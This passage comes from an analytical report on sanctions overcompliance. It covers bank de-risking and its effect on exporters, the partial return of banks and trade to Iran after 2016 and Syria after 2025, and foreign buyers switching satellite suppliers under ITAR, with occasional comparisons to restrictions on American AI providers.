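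These counts don't show why the relationships ended. The decline began before the BNP Paribas fine, and banks had been shrinking their foreign business since the 2008 financial crisis. However, Borchert and colleagues found that the concentration of business between each pair of countries barely changed until 2014, then rose steadily until 2022. The timing of that rise suggests a role for enforcement.

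### What it did to exporters

Borchert and colleagues also studied what happened to ordinary companies in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020 when their local banks lost a correspondent. They used surveys of 23 banks to find out which had lost correspondents and when. They matched the branches of these banks to exporters in the same town, and compared exporters in affected towns with similar ones elsewhere that had exported as much beforehand. The matched sample had 23,751 companies in 706 places.

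Right after the loss, companies in affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export than the comparison group, and after four years the gap was 35 points. Export revenue was 53% lower after two years. Companies sold more at home, but not enough to make up for the lost exports. After four years, they employed about 12% fewer people than similar companies elsewhere.

The long-run estimates depend considerably on the method. A later version matched each company to its own main bank instead of to every bank in town. IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), a column by two of the researchers, reports that with this method the gap in the likelihood of exporting was 5.2 percentage points at first and 19.8 after four years, when export revenue was 57% lower. The size of the four-year effect is also uncertain because few comparable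 companies remain by then, but the effect was large and grew over time under both methods.

The researchers also made a rougher comparison of 17 countries in emerging Europe before and after the BNP Paribas fine. In countries that had lost many correspondent banks, export growth fell by 8 percentage points more than in the others, and import growth by 24 points more. Trade in the two groups could have diverged for other reasons, so the evidence on individual companies is better.

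Most of these companies had done nothing to attract the attention of American regulators. They lost access because a foreign bank they had never dealt with decided that their own bank was not worth the trouble. The 2024 column also found larger losses among smaller and younger companies, and among those whose bank already had few correspondents. The last finding is some of the best evidence in banking that a second supplier reduces the damage, though the second supplier belonged to the exporter's bank rather than to the exporter.

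The study can't show that the correspondents overcomplied. Some of the local banks may have had poor controls, and the rules may have been meant to make correspondents cut ties with such banks.

### Low profits, money-laundering rules or intimidation

Official bodies have mostly blamed de-risking on low profits. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, said in 2021 that profitability was the main cause, ahead of fear of supervisors, lower appetite for risk and concern about reputation. The Treasury reached a similar conclusion in 2023. A practitioner quoted in the trade press article *Why are banks withdrawing from correspondent banking*, published by TXF, says that checking a small bank costs at least as much as checking a large one, and that withdrawal is still a commercial decision. An economist at the World Trade Organization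 told TXF that there was only anecdotal evidence that customer checks restrict banking in poor regions.

Borchert and colleagues asked 91 local banks in 28 countries why their correspondent banks had withdrawn. 37% said the main reason was that their business was too small to justify the cost of extra checks, and 32% said it was stricter enforcement of the rules on money laundering and terrorist financing. Only 3% named weaker demand from their own customers. The local banks were guessing at their correspondents' motives, and their answers don't fully separate profit from regulation, because the most common one is about profit but the cost of the extra checks comes from regulation.

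Correspondent banking had low margins before 2014 too, so low profit can't be the whole reason banks dropped customers. Costs and the fear of penalties also rose. Profit explains which customers the banks dropped once costs had risen. With a clearer rule, banks would have kept some of them, but not the smallest.

Money-laundering rules are harder to separate from sanctions, since the same staff enforce both. The US Government Accountability Office asked nine aid organisations about their work in Venezuela, and all nine said that banks had closed their accounts or had delayed or rejected payments because of concerns about US sanctions. In the same 2021 report, which Turner quotes, Treasury officials replied that banks' money-laundering checks cause such delays in all conflict zones, even those without US sanctions. Answers from nine organisations in one country, with no comparison group, can't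 show whether the officials are right. If they are, some of the refusals that aid groups blame on sanctions would happen anyway.

A South African study from 2011 looked at bank caution that didn't depend on sanctions. The law allowed banks to make simpler identity checks on customers with low incomes, but many banks chose not to. *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* (2024) lists the 14 reasons that emerged from interviews with compliance officers and two workshops. One was unclear law, which led officers to design checks that would satisfy several possible readings. Officers also built systems for rules they expected to come later, because changing the systems twice would be expensive. Other reasons included fear of penalties, a belief that the supervisor was intolerant of mistakes, procedures copied from British banks and software that was hard to change. The interviews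 don't show how much each reason mattered, but they do show that banks overcomply for administrative as well as legal reasons, and that an expected rule can make banks cautious before it exists.

Some refusals seem to be mistakes. Turner examined the terms of service of two American digital payment companies. One listed 30 "sanctioned" countries and regions and the other listed 42 prohibited ones, but only seven on each list were under US sanctions broad enough to forbid the service. Both excluded Ethiopia, a country of 120 million people, where OFAC had sanctioned three individuals and two organisations. In Turner's experience, companies usually produce such lists because they confuse sanctions on a country with sanctions on a few people in it, though these two may have decided that the distinction wasn't worth their time. They are probably the companies in the sanctions literature most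 similar to an AI provider, because they serve huge numbers of customers online, earn little from each and can exclude a country by adding a line to a list.

Some commentators believe that the US government keeps its rules vague on purpose, so that companies will do more than it could openly demand. There is some support for this. Secondary sanctions are meant to make foreign companies stop business that US law doesn't forbid them. In October 2019 guidance on humanitarian trade with Iran, the Treasury accused the Iranian government of using such trade to evade sanctions, and implied that an innocent company might face sanctions for dealing even indirectly with the wrong Iranian buyer. Banks could reasonably take this as advice to stay away. But the government has also issued licences and guidance to encourage aid payments, and Verdier notes reports that officials were surprised by how quickly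 companies left Russia in 2022. The theory probably fits some programmes, above all those on Iran, much better than others.

Companies may also misstate their motives. The European Union forbids its companies to comply with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. A company that fears American penalties more than European ones can't admit to obeying the American rules, so it may leave the sanctioned country altogether and cite low profits, reputational risk or money laundering concerns. Verdier, following the French lawyer Emmanuel Breen, calls this covert compliance. Surveys in Europe could therefore understate the effect of US sanctions, and a foreign government's attempt to stop overcompliance may produce more of it.

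### German banks at home and abroad

*Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2018) examines eleven cases in which the EU or the United Nations froze the assets of people or organisations in a country. It uses the monthly reports that German banks must send the central bank on their assets in each foreign country, with separate reports for their branches and subsidiaries abroad. The data cover 2002 to 2015 and include about 2.4 million observations. The paper compares each bank's lending and other assets in countries with newly sanctioned targets to its assets elsewhere, and to other banks' assets in the same country, before and after the sanctions.

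Banks in Germany cut their assets in the sanctioned countries by 38%. Most of these sanctions named only a limited number of targets, so a fall of this size looks like overcompliance. But the data don't identify individual borrowers, and if the named targets had accounted for 38% of the lending, the banks would have cut only what the law required. Sanctions on large companies can also damage a whole economy, which gives banks a commercial reason to lend less there.

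The banks' foreign affiliates, by contrast, made no significant change on average. Those in FATF countries, including the parent banks in Germany, cut their assets by 27%, while those outside the FATF increased theirs by 66%. The increase started from a small base, since affiliates outside the FATF held only 2.6% of all the affiliates' assets in sanctioned countries at the end of 2015. *Financial sanctions*, the researchers' summary of their final results in The Conversation, gives larger figures. Affiliates outside the FATF raised their positions by 95% relative to German banks inside it, and those in countries on the FATF's blacklist by 151%.

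Some of the business that moved may have been legal, and the banking groups may have shifted it to places where the paperwork cost less, which would mean the parent banks had been overcomplying. The 2018 paper suggests such a shift, and also found signs that parents sent more money to affiliates that had started business in sanctioned countries, although only six years of data support that finding. Alternatively, some affiliates may have made loans that the sanctions prohibited, which would be undercompliance. The data can't show which explanation is right, and both may be true of the same banking group.

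Efing, Goldbach and colleagues (2023) add in the published version that some affiliates lent more because their host countries had not imposed the sanctions. But lending also rose in host countries that had imposed the same sanctions as Germany, if their institutions and policies against crime were weak. So even a rule that many governments adopt may push business towards the places that enforce it least.

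The stripping cases are clearer evidence that banks can do too little to comply. BNP Paribas and Commerzbank were not timid about sanctions law before they were fined. Commerzbank paid $1.45 billion in 2015 to settle allegations of moving money for blacklisted clients such as Iran. Deutsche Bank paid $630 million in 2017 over the laundering of more than $10 billion of Russian money. Borchert and colleagues think that large fines have since been effective against sanctions violations, though money-laundering fines have continued to rise. The same bank may be tempted to break the law for a large, profitable client and also turn away a charity because its account brings in too little to justify checking whether serving it is legal.

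### Where the refused customers went

Some customers found another bank, but at a higher cost. In the survey by Borchert and colleagues, local banks that kept their access to correspondents said its cost had risen by 35% on average between 2017 and 2019. The share of all correspondents that were banks in the United States and Germany fell from 73% in 2013 to 60% in 2019. Banks elsewhere filled only part of the gap, so payments passed through more intermediaries. These extra links could also fail. According to GTR's *The new iron curtain*, some banks in Central Asia and the Caucasus that had no large Western correspondent got their dollars through a Russian bank, and lost that access after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

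Other customers lost the business and didn't replace it. Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues report in the final version of their exporter study that some companies shut down.

The remaining customers left the regulated system, or at least its most closely watched parts. In a 2015 World Bank survey of money transfer companies, which migrants use to send wages home, nearly half said that banks had notified them of account closures. Many had turned to other channels or to personal bank accounts. Turner describes aid groups that carry cash or use unregulated channels, and the researchers at the Bank for International Settlements warned that the loss of correspondent banks could push more payments the same way. The warning is plausible and appears in nearly every source, but unregulated payments leave few records, and nobody seems to have measured how much money moved. There is strong evidence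 that some of the customers whom banks refused turned to unregulated channels, but only weak evidence on whether the share was 2% or 30%.

Most users stayed with the dollar system, which had no equal, through a decade of harsh and rather unpredictable enforcement. More than ten years after the BNP Paribas fine, the dollar still made up about 58% of central banks' reserves, 47% of payments over SWIFT and 84% of trade finance on that network, according to 2024 figures that Turner collects. SWIFT's figures would miss payments that had moved to another network, so they understate any departure. But staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York wrote in 2023 that the alternative payment systems were still limited in scope, although they could weaken sanctions over time. AI buyers may find it easier to leave, because a company can change its AI supplier without persuading its customers and other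 suppliers to change too.

### Whether overcompliance is a useful word

Verdier uses "overcompliance" for several different things. A US bank may end all its dealings with a Russian bank when the law prohibits only certain accounts. It may drop a company that is not under sanctions because one of its executives is. A European bank may obey American sanctions that don't bind it. Turner also counts companies that have misunderstood the law. Alena Douhan, the UN special rapporteur on unilateral sanctions, defines overcompliance as "self-imposed restraints that go beyond the restrictions mandated by sanctions", whether the motive is to avoid risk, protect a reputation or save money.

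All of these definitions assume that somebody can say where the law's requirements end. Verdier doubts that companies can, given the rough proxies they rely on, and thinks it unrealistic to expect them to follow the exact boundary. A refusal that looks excessive afterwards may have been sensible given the information available at the time. Verdier therefore sees overcompliance as a rational response to uncertainty, and quotes Breen's remark that prudence is part of every compliance programme.

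Douhan and Verdier disagree most about whether overcompliance matters. Douhan's 2022 report describes it as a significant new danger to international law and human rights, and maintains that the overwhelming majority of unilateral sanctions are illegal. Verdier replies that someone who rejects the sanctions themselves has no particular reason to care about the excess, since the required part would be just as wrong. On this view, the complaint makes sense only for people who accept the government's aims and think companies are defeating them. Turner is roughly in between, welcoming overcompliance against a military aggressor but not when it keeps food and medicine from people in poor countries. Verdier also makes an exception for harm to innocent third parties, because neither companies nor governments have enough reason to prevent it.

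The part of Verdier's argument most relevant to AI is the distinction between economic sanctions and money-laundering rules. Sanctions are meant to hurt a country's economy, so a bank that refuses more Russian business than it has to may still serve the policy. Money-laundering rules are meant to stop criminal payments, and refusing an innocent customer does nothing to stop them. A safety restriction on AI is more like a money-laundering rule. The stated purpose of the June 2026 order was to prevent misuse, not to weaken the economies of Germany or Japan, so Verdier's defence of overcompliance mostly doesn't apply to an AI provider that blocks harmless foreign customers. It would apply only if the provider couldn't distinguish those customers from attackers and the attackers had no comparable model to use instead.

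## Iran after 2016 and Syria after 2025: what happened when sanctions were eased

The large fines explain why banks turned customers away, but they don't show whether banks would take those customers back under gentler rules. The United States and Europe lifted many sanctions on Iran in January 2016, and the United States restored its own in 2018. Relief for Syria began in May 2025 and has continued since. Both cases are imperfect tests because some restrictions remained and the local banks were weak. Still, in both countries, some trade resumed well before the big Western banks returned.

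### What the Iran deal lifted and what it left

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief, which took effect on 16 January 2016. The European Union ended its ban on Iranian oil, and most Iranian banks could use the SWIFT payment network again. The United States suspended most of its secondary sanctions, so a foreign company could buy Iranian oil without risking its access to the American market.

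The United States kept its primary sanctions, so Americans still could not do business with Iran, and no bank could send an Iranian payment through New York. It also kept its sanctions on the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force with large and often hidden business interests. A foreign bank that handled a significant payment for a company owned by the Guards could still lose its American accounts. A German bank could therefore lawfully finance a sale of machinery to an Iranian factory only if it kept dollars and American staff out of the deal and made sure that the Guards didn't secretly own the factory.

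Iranian officials soon complained that the sanctions relief had little practical effect. In May 2016 John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, met large European banks in London and told them that they had nothing to fear from legitimate business with Iran if they made their normal checks. According to Turner, few banks took up that business.

Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer, who had run the Treasury's sanctions campaign against Iran until 2011, answered in the *Wall Street Journal* that week. He objected that the US government wanted European banks to do what it still forbade American banks to do, and that Kerry had offered no assurance about how regulators and prosecutors would later view the business. He wrote that HSBC had no intention of doing any new business involving Iran. Standard Chartered also ruled out new Iranian business, and Deutsche Bank said it would generally continue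 to restrict it.

All three of these banks had paid penalties over sanctions, so they were not a neutral sample. Turner estimates that US agencies had collected more than $15 billion from financial institutions in the years before the deal. Banks whose settlements barred new high-risk business were obliged to stay out of Iran, so their absence was not overcompliance.

In October 2016 the Treasury tried again with written guidance. It confirmed that foreign banks could handle dollar payments involving Iran if the money never touched the American financial system, and that a bank did not normally have to repeat its customer's checks on an Iranian buyer. The second point addressed the hours of checking that make small customers unprofitable. The largest banks still did not change their position, but some smaller ones did. In September 2017, twenty months after the relief began, Austria's Oberbank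 and Denmark's Danske Bank signed agreements to finance exports to Iran, worth up to €1 billion and €500 million respectively. Oberbank withdrew in June 2018, after the US had left the deal.

### How much trade returned

The European Commission's trade statistics show a much larger recovery than the banks' replies suggest. The figures below are rounded and in billions of euros.

| Year | EU exports to Iran | EU imports from Iran | Total |
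|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, before the EU oil embargo | 10.5 | 17.3 | 27.8 |
| 2015, before the relief | 6.5 | 1.2 | 7.7 |
| 2017, the first full year after the relief | 10.8 | 10.1 | 20.9 |
| 2019, after US sanctions returned | 4.5 | 0.7 | 5.2 |

Within two years, total trade had recovered to three-quarters of its 2011 level, and European exports slightly exceeded their 2011 level. Most of the growth in imports was oil, which a few large refiners buy in cargoes big enough to make it worth arranging payment through smaller banks with little American business. Most of the old trade evidently returned despite overcompliance by the biggest banks. Overcompliance probably made that trade more expensive and seems to have hurt long-term projects more than shipments.

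Total, the French oil company, signed a contract in July 2017 to develop a large Iranian gas field with two partners. The first stage was to cost about $2 billion, and Total's share was about half. By May 2018 Total had spent less than €40 million. Iran's national airline had ordered 100 aircraft from Airbus, which needed American licences because its planes contain American parts. Three had arrived when the Treasury announced it would revoke the licences.

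President Trump withdrew from the agreement on 8 May 2018, and the secondary sanctions were back in full by November. Total said that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing and that it would leave Iran unless Washington gave it a waiver, which it did not get. The EU responded by forbidding European companies to obey the restored sanctions, but trade between the EU and Iran still fell by three-quarters between 2017 and 2019.

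In hindsight, HSBC's refusal does not seem excessive. The banks that stayed away acted as if policy was likely to change again, and it did. A bank that had gone back on the first day would have had less than 28 months of business before the withdrawal, and at most six more to wind it down. Turner argues that even a renewed agreement might not bring companies back, because a later president could reverse it again, and that foreign investment can't be quickly stopped and restarted.

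### INSTEX, the channel that carried one payment

In January 2019, France, Germany and the United Kingdom registered a company in Paris called INSTEX (Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges). It was meant to let European companies keep trading with Iran without money crossing the Iranian border.

Suppose a German company sells €1 million of medicine to a hospital in Tehran, and an Italian importer buys €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian farmer. Normally the hospital would pay the German company, the importer would pay the farmer, and a bank would have to handle each payment. Under INSTEX, the importer would pay the German company in euros, and a partner organisation in Tehran would arrange for the hospital to pay the farmer in rials, so no money would cross Iran's border.

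INSTEX completed only one transaction, in March 2020, for medical goods worth about €500,000. Its owners, by then ten European states, dissolved it in March 2023.

INSTEX offset payments for European exports to Iran against payments for imports, so it needed the two to be roughly equal. In 2019 Europe bought €0.7 billion from Iran and sold it €4.5 billion, so even if every deal had gone through INSTEX, it could have settled only about 16% of European exports. Oil purchases would have closed the gap, but US sanctions threatened those purchases most. The founders began with food, medicine and medical devices, which the US already exempted, so INSTEX did nothing for the goods that most needed a new channel.

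INSTEX also depended on companies that were exposed to American pressure. In May 2019 a senior Treasury official warned its president that anyone involved could lose access to the US financial system. A drug manufacturer with American customers had no reason to take that risk for one sale to Iran, and an exporter that used INSTEX still needed an ordinary European bank to receive the money. Iran wanted oil sales or credit. When the European owners closed INSTEX, they blamed Iranian obstruction. They had an interest in blaming Iran, and INSTEX offered so little that it can't have seemed worth many concessions to Tehran.

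In Syria in Figures (2025), a bulletin on the Syrian economy, the consultant Stephen Fallon cites INSTEX as evidence that market forces don't move without strong incentives. That seems right, but INSTEX also lacked capacity, since no incentive for exporters could have created the missing imports. Three of Europe's largest governments wanted an alternative to the dollar system for four years and did not get a usable one. Foreign buyers of AI start from a better position, because capable open-weight models already exist. But their governments' announcements about independence from American AI are weak evidence that buyers will leave. Better evidence would be whether the substitutes can do the work and whether their suppliers can withstand American pressure.

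### Syria's relief, step by step

On 13 May 2025, five months after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad, President Trump announced that the US would lift its sanctions on Syria. The first measures followed on 23 May. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the Treasury authorised a broad range of business under General License 25 and let American banks hold correspondent accounts for the state-owned Commercial Bank of Syria. The State Department suspended, for 180 days, the secondary sanctions in the Caesar Act, a 2019 law aimed at foreigners who dealt with Assad's government. The EU lifted most of its economic sanctions on Syria the same month.

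Trump then ended the whole Syria programme from 1 July but kept sanctions on named people such as Assad's associates. Congress repealed the Caesar Act in December 2025. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, points out that the repeal has no conditions and no way to bring the sanctions back automatically. The last big step came on 24 August 2026, when the US took Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism (The Straits Times, *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor list, lifting major investment obstacle*, 2026).

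Syrian officials expected banks to return quickly. In June 2025 Abdulkader Husrieh, then governor of the central bank, announced the first SWIFT transfer since the war began, to an Italian bank, and said that transactions with American banks could begin within weeks (Azhari, 2025, *Exclusive-Syria completes first global SWIFT transfer since war, governor says*). Later that month he told The National (2025) that local banks would generally have correspondent banks within weeks. But The National's *Legacy socialism, vested interests, banks that say no* (2026) reported in February 2026 that Syrian banks were still struggling to open accounts in Europe and the US, and that ties had begun to return only in the previous few weeks.

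Some trade resumed soon after sanctions were eased. According to S&P Global (2025), a ship left the port of Tartous on 1 September 2025 with about 640,000 barrels of crude, Syria's first such export in 14 years, and unloaded in Italy. As in Iran, an oil cargo was large enough to justify special arrangements.

### Which banks came back

Most of the banks that moved first in Syria had never left. Qatar National Bank kept its Syrian licence throughout the war and became the first bank in the country to enable international Mastercard payments, according to *Syria's Return to Global Finance Hampered by Banking Sector* (Domat, 2026). Jordan's Arab Bank, which owns 53% of a Syrian subsidiary, hopes to expand there. Global Finance lists Lebanese and Bahraini banks that also kept minimal operations going. This fits the earlier model of return thresholds, in which a company that has already paid the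 cost of entering a market will stay in it at a level of risk that keeps newcomers out.

Few foreign companies have entered Syria's banking sector. MEED's *Gulf liquidity outpaces Syria's financial reconnection* (2026) described foreign banks' moves in June as thin and counted only one new foreign shareholder, a Qatari company that took 49% of Shahba Bank. Turkish and Jordanian banks have applied for licences, but Domat reports that Syria has not yet granted any.

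Among large Western banks, JPMorgan has gone furthest in returning to Syria. In July 2026 it joined Gulf banks in arranging about $7 billion of debt for a Qatari company's projects there, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Al Bilad (2026), a Bahraini newspaper. In October it helped Syria's central bank issue a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay an exporter once the documents are in order, for fuel from Saudi Aramco. It was the central bank's first through a major American bank in 14 years (Attal (2026), *Central Bank of Syria executes first U.S. bank LC in 14 years*). A finance professor quoted in Deeb (2026), *Syria’s first letter of credit in 14 years*, cautioned that a single operation mattered far more as a symbol than for the economy.

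Other American banks have mainly held talks with Syrian officials. Citibank held a workshop on dollar payments with Syria's central bank in July, according to *Syria's central bank, Citibank discuss dollar clearing and correspondent banking* (Jeles, 2026), and Syria's finance ministry reported talks with Bank of America in August. Most of these accounts come from Syrian officials or the state news agency, which have an incentive to make a meeting sound like progress. Domat concluded in late November that Western banks "remain shy".

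### What the others say holds them back

Until August 2026, the most common explanation for banks staying out of Syria was the country's terrorism listing. In a July letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, American lawmakers said US banks had been clear about this. The banks cited legal, insurance and reputational risks, export controls, the reaction of their own correspondent banks, and fear of massive fines. Bourse & Bazaar Foundation's *U.S. Removes Last Major Legal Barrier to Syria’s Economic Reintegration* (2026) adds that banks worried about lawsuits from victims if money they had handled ended up paying for an attack. Because these legal risks were real, a bank that stayed out of Syria in 2025 may have overcomplied with the sanctions but read the rest of the law correctly.

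Banks also doubt their Syrian counterparts. Fallon told The National (2025) in October that nobody really knew what had happened inside Syria's central bank during its isolation. The economy still runs largely on cash, which makes the origin of money hard to trace. The central bank's current governor, Safwat Raslan, treats compliance with international standards as essential to reconnecting the banks, and an international evaluation of Syria's money-laundering controls, the first since 2006, is due in 2027 (Ali (2026), in *Syria advances monetary reforms, moves to reconnect with global banking system*). The theory of waiting recommends delay when useful information is on its way, so it supports a foreign bank's decision to wait for the result.

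Duarte-Peña (2026), a UN sanctions officer writing in a personal capacity, notes in *Syria* that hundreds of people and companies remain under American, European or British sanctions, and that ownership and control rules require banks to find out who is behind each customer. Duarte-Peña counts overcompliance as a further problem but doesn't try to separate it from these costs.

Fear of a reversal gets less attention over Syria than it did over Iran. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), an American law firm, did warn clients that the US could withdraw the relief if it decided that Syria had broken its commitments. The repeal of the Caesar Act has since made the most threatening sanctions harder to restore, but banks still haven't hurried back. This suggests that the cost of re-entry can keep banks away even when volatility contributes little.

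People close to the process have repeatedly named a single decisive obstacle, and banks have stayed cautious after each one was removed. In New Lines Magazine's *Syria Quietly Reconnects to the Global Financial System* (2026), an American banker advising the government said that real financial activity depended on Syria's central bank opening an account at the Federal Reserve in New York. Syria announced the reopening of that account on 28 February 2026, but three and a half months later MEED still expected many correspondent banks to hold back. In August the foreign minister called the terrorism listing the "last obstacle". The three months since the listing was lifted are too short a period to judge its effect, but only one letter of credit has followed. When several obstacles are each enough to keep a bank out, removing one has no visible effect while the others remain.

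### Licences, comfort letters and the humanitarian exemption

Governments have tried to reduce this caution without abandoning sanctions, most often by issuing general licences. Banks remained reluctant after the Afghan licences described earlier, and Syria's General License 25 didn't produce the correspondent banks that Husrieh expected within weeks. The relief for the Commercial Bank of Syria shows one reason. An opinion article, Al Majalla's *New Syria sanctions relief (and risks) explained*, pointed out that the bank was still under sanctions over weapons proliferation, and that American banks opening an account for it still had to meet every other requirement. The relief removed one source of liability, but banks still had to pay for the checks.

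An agency can also withdraw a licence as easily as it issued one. In 2016 the Treasury issued a general licence that let foreign subsidiaries of American companies trade with Iran. It revoked the licence in June 2018 and gave them until November to end that trade. A company that had relied on the licence was not fined, but it lost whatever it had spent on entering the market. Licences are therefore better at clarifying what is allowed than at keeping the rules stable.

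A comfort letter is a government's written assurance to a company that it doesn't object to a particular deal. It is almost the reverse of an is-informed letter, and it has the best record of getting a named bank to act. In January 2020 a Geneva bank handled a €2.3 million payment for cancer and transplant drugs for Iran, after Switzerland negotiated assurances from the US Treasury in exchange for detailed reporting. In 2023 JPMorgan processed some payments for Russia's state agricultural bank after Washington reassured it. Both cases were small. The Swiss channel handled few later payments, partly because Iran couldn't move enough of its money to Switzerland. JPMorgan stopped within months, after Russia left the agreement on Ukrainian grain exports that the payments were meant to support.

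Comfort letters fail when something other than fear of sanctions is blocking a deal. In January 2022 the US Treasury sent Lebanon a letter to settle fears that bringing in Egyptian gas through Syria would breach the Caesar Act. Egypt asked for further assurances, and the World Bank withheld its loan pending reforms in Lebanon. The gas did not flow while Assad was in power.

The broadest remedy is the humanitarian exemption in UN Security Council Resolution 2664, adopted in December 2022. It allows UN bodies and certain other groups, including charities that take part in UN response plans, to pay for or deliver humanitarian aid without breaching the UN's asset freezes. The US Treasury added similar licences to many of its own sanctions programmes within two weeks. Banks could then rely on one standard text, where previously each programme had a different exception or none.

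It is much less certain whether the exemption changed what banks do. No study seems to have compared their treatment of aid payments before and after the resolution, which a proper test would need. Duarte-Peña still described overcompliance as a reality in Syria more than three years later, but that remark covers commercial business too. The effect is probably modest because the exemption, like the Afghan licences, does nothing to make a small payment profitable. It would help with such payments only if it persuaded managers and New York correspondent banks to accept much shorter checks.

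That makes the incentive to serve the customer at least as important as the wording of the relief, and here AI providers differ from banks. Anthropic made Fable 5 available again the day after the Commerce Department lifted its order, because it wanted the revenue and returning cost it almost nothing. An employer that has blocked an AI tool for its staff, or a foreign buyer that has moved its work elsewhere, might act more like the banks and return slowly, because each would have to pay to come back and could manage without doing so.

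## Satellites, AI chips and office software: foreign buyers who changed supplier

When the US government restricted what American companies could sell, some foreign customers had to decide whether to keep buying from suppliers that still wanted their business. Satellite operators faced this choice after 1999, Chinese technology companies have faced it since 2022, and the International Criminal Court faced it in 2025. Some of them switched suppliers, though in the Chinese case it is hard to tell whether the companies or their government made the decision.

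### Why a television satellite became a munition

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American company Loral, crashed just after launch. An insurance broker wanted an explanation before arranging cover for more Chinese launches, so engineers from Loral and from Hughes, another American manufacturer, joined a review of the failure. No US official took part. Satellite rockets have much in common with ballistic missiles, and according to The Space Review, a congressional review concluded that the engineers had given China technical information without the required State Department licences. Loral and Hughes later settled for $20m and $32m.

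In 1996 the Clinton administration had moved commercial satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. Some members of Congress blamed this change for the leak, and a 1998 defence law reversed it. From March 1999, satellites that relayed television fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which also covered missiles. This was partly a return to earlier practice, because the munitions list had covered these satellites for most of the time since 1976 (Hoffner 2020, *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*).

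The rules slowed sales because buying a satellite involves years of technical discussions. An operator in Indonesia has to discuss the design with the manufacturer, its insurers need to know what might fail, and the launch company needs to know how the satellite fits on the rocket. Under ITAR, an American manufacturer needed the State Department's permission to share technical data with each of these foreign companies. The operator could not know when the permission would arrive, and any delay to the satellite would also delay the revenue from it.

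According to the law firm Milbank, ITAR also applied to any foreign-made item that contained an ITAR-controlled item. So a French satellite with one controlled American component needed US government approval before it could go to China for launch. Com Dev, a Canadian maker of satellite equipment, had not lost any supplier, but it told Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008) that it used to buy a lot of American material and had cut back because "the delays in getting licenses are unacceptable".

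### What happened to the American share

American manufacturers clearly lost ground after 1999, but the size of the loss and its length depend on the measure.

| American share of | Before the transfer | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) | 69% (2013) |
| Commercial communications satellites ordered worldwide | About 80% (late 1990s) | About 50% (2000) | About 50% or less in the following years |

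The revenue figures come from Hoffner and the order figures from Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same*. The revenue series records a satellite in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. Hoffner uses this lag to argue that the 63% mostly reflects satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied. That is a good point about the starting level, but the same lag means that the 41% reflects orders from roughly 1999 to 2002, just after the transfer, which fits quite well with the explanation that buyers left.

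The lag also makes the recovery more striking, because manufacturers won the orders behind the 69% while ITAR was still in force. But the revenue series seems to include satellites for the US government, which was never likely to buy abroad. The order figures better reflect what foreign buyers chose, and they show a weaker recovery or none.

Worldwide revenue from making satellites also fell, from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, according to Satellite Today (2000), which said it might be impossible to tell how much of the lost American share was due to the controls. The slump probably reduced that share as well as total sales, because the telecoms crash hit American customers hard. Iridium and Globalstar, which had each ordered dozens of satellites, went bankrupt.

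European subsidies can't explain the sudden fall, because governments had been subsidising their manufacturers steadily for decades. The exchange rate is a more plausible cause. The euro fell from about $1.17 at its launch in January 1999 to about $0.83 in October 2000, which made European satellites much cheaper in dollars. It was above $1.50 for much of 2008, when American manufacturers were recovering. Some buyers who seemed to be avoiding American regulation may therefore have switched because of price.

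Companies in the industry blame the controls more firmly. In a 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, 202 space companies put their lost foreign sales at $2.35 billion between 2003 and 2006, about 1% of the industry's revenue. In a later Commerce Department survey, 257 companies said the rules had encouraged foreign organisations to design out American parts or avoid buying them. These companies wanted looser rules and were partly guessing at their customers' motives. Their most credible answer may be about their own behaviour. In the same survey, 336 companies, about a quarter of those who answered, said they had avoided exporting products subject to ITAR. Some of that was presumably overcompliance, though a small company may not have been able to afford the licences.

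### Satellites without American parts

In 2002 the French manufacturer Alcatel Space began to market a satellite it called "ITAR-free", with no controlled American parts. The Space Review reports that Alcatel's market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004. Europe already had capable manufacturers, so the substitute was fairly close, but it still took three years to reach the market and another three to reach orbit, on a Chinese rocket in April 2005.

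These buyers chose satellites without American parts mainly so that they could use cheap Chinese rockets. American law had effectively closed Chinese launches to satellites with American parts, and the buyers understood this ban well. China's bid to launch a satellite for the European operator Eutelsat may have been as much as 40% below Western competitors' bids, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*. Indosat, an Indonesian operator, also ordered a satellite without American parts so that it could use a Chinese rocket.

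Buyers who left only to escape delay and uncertainty seem to have been much rarer. Based on conversations with satellite executives, The Space Review estimated that American manufacturers had lost between $2.5 billion and $6 billion since 1999, mainly because of ITAR. Only three to six of the lost contracts were outside China, which is few for a period of more than five years, since operators worldwide order perhaps twenty large communications satellites in a typical year. The executives had reason to exaggerate their losses, which makes the small number more convincing.

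By 2013 the successor company, Thales Alenia Space, had given up its ITAR-free line. A State Department investigation had found that the satellites contained controlled American parts, because suppliers such as Aeroflex of New York had sold the parts without the necessary licences. So the main substitute for American satellites had depended on American suppliers. Buyers of foreign AI models could have the same problem, since many of those models run on American chips.

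The US government was slow to reverse its policy. In 2011, officials at the State and Defense departments concluded that commercial communications satellites could leave the munitions list without threatening national security (Satellite Today, 2011). Congress repealed the 1998 provision in the defence act for fiscal 2013 (Ostrove, *Changing U.S. Export Laws Affect Satellite Production Going Forward*), and control of the satellites returned to the Commerce Department in November 2014. The reversal was only partial, because Congress kept the ban on sending any American satellite or component to China.

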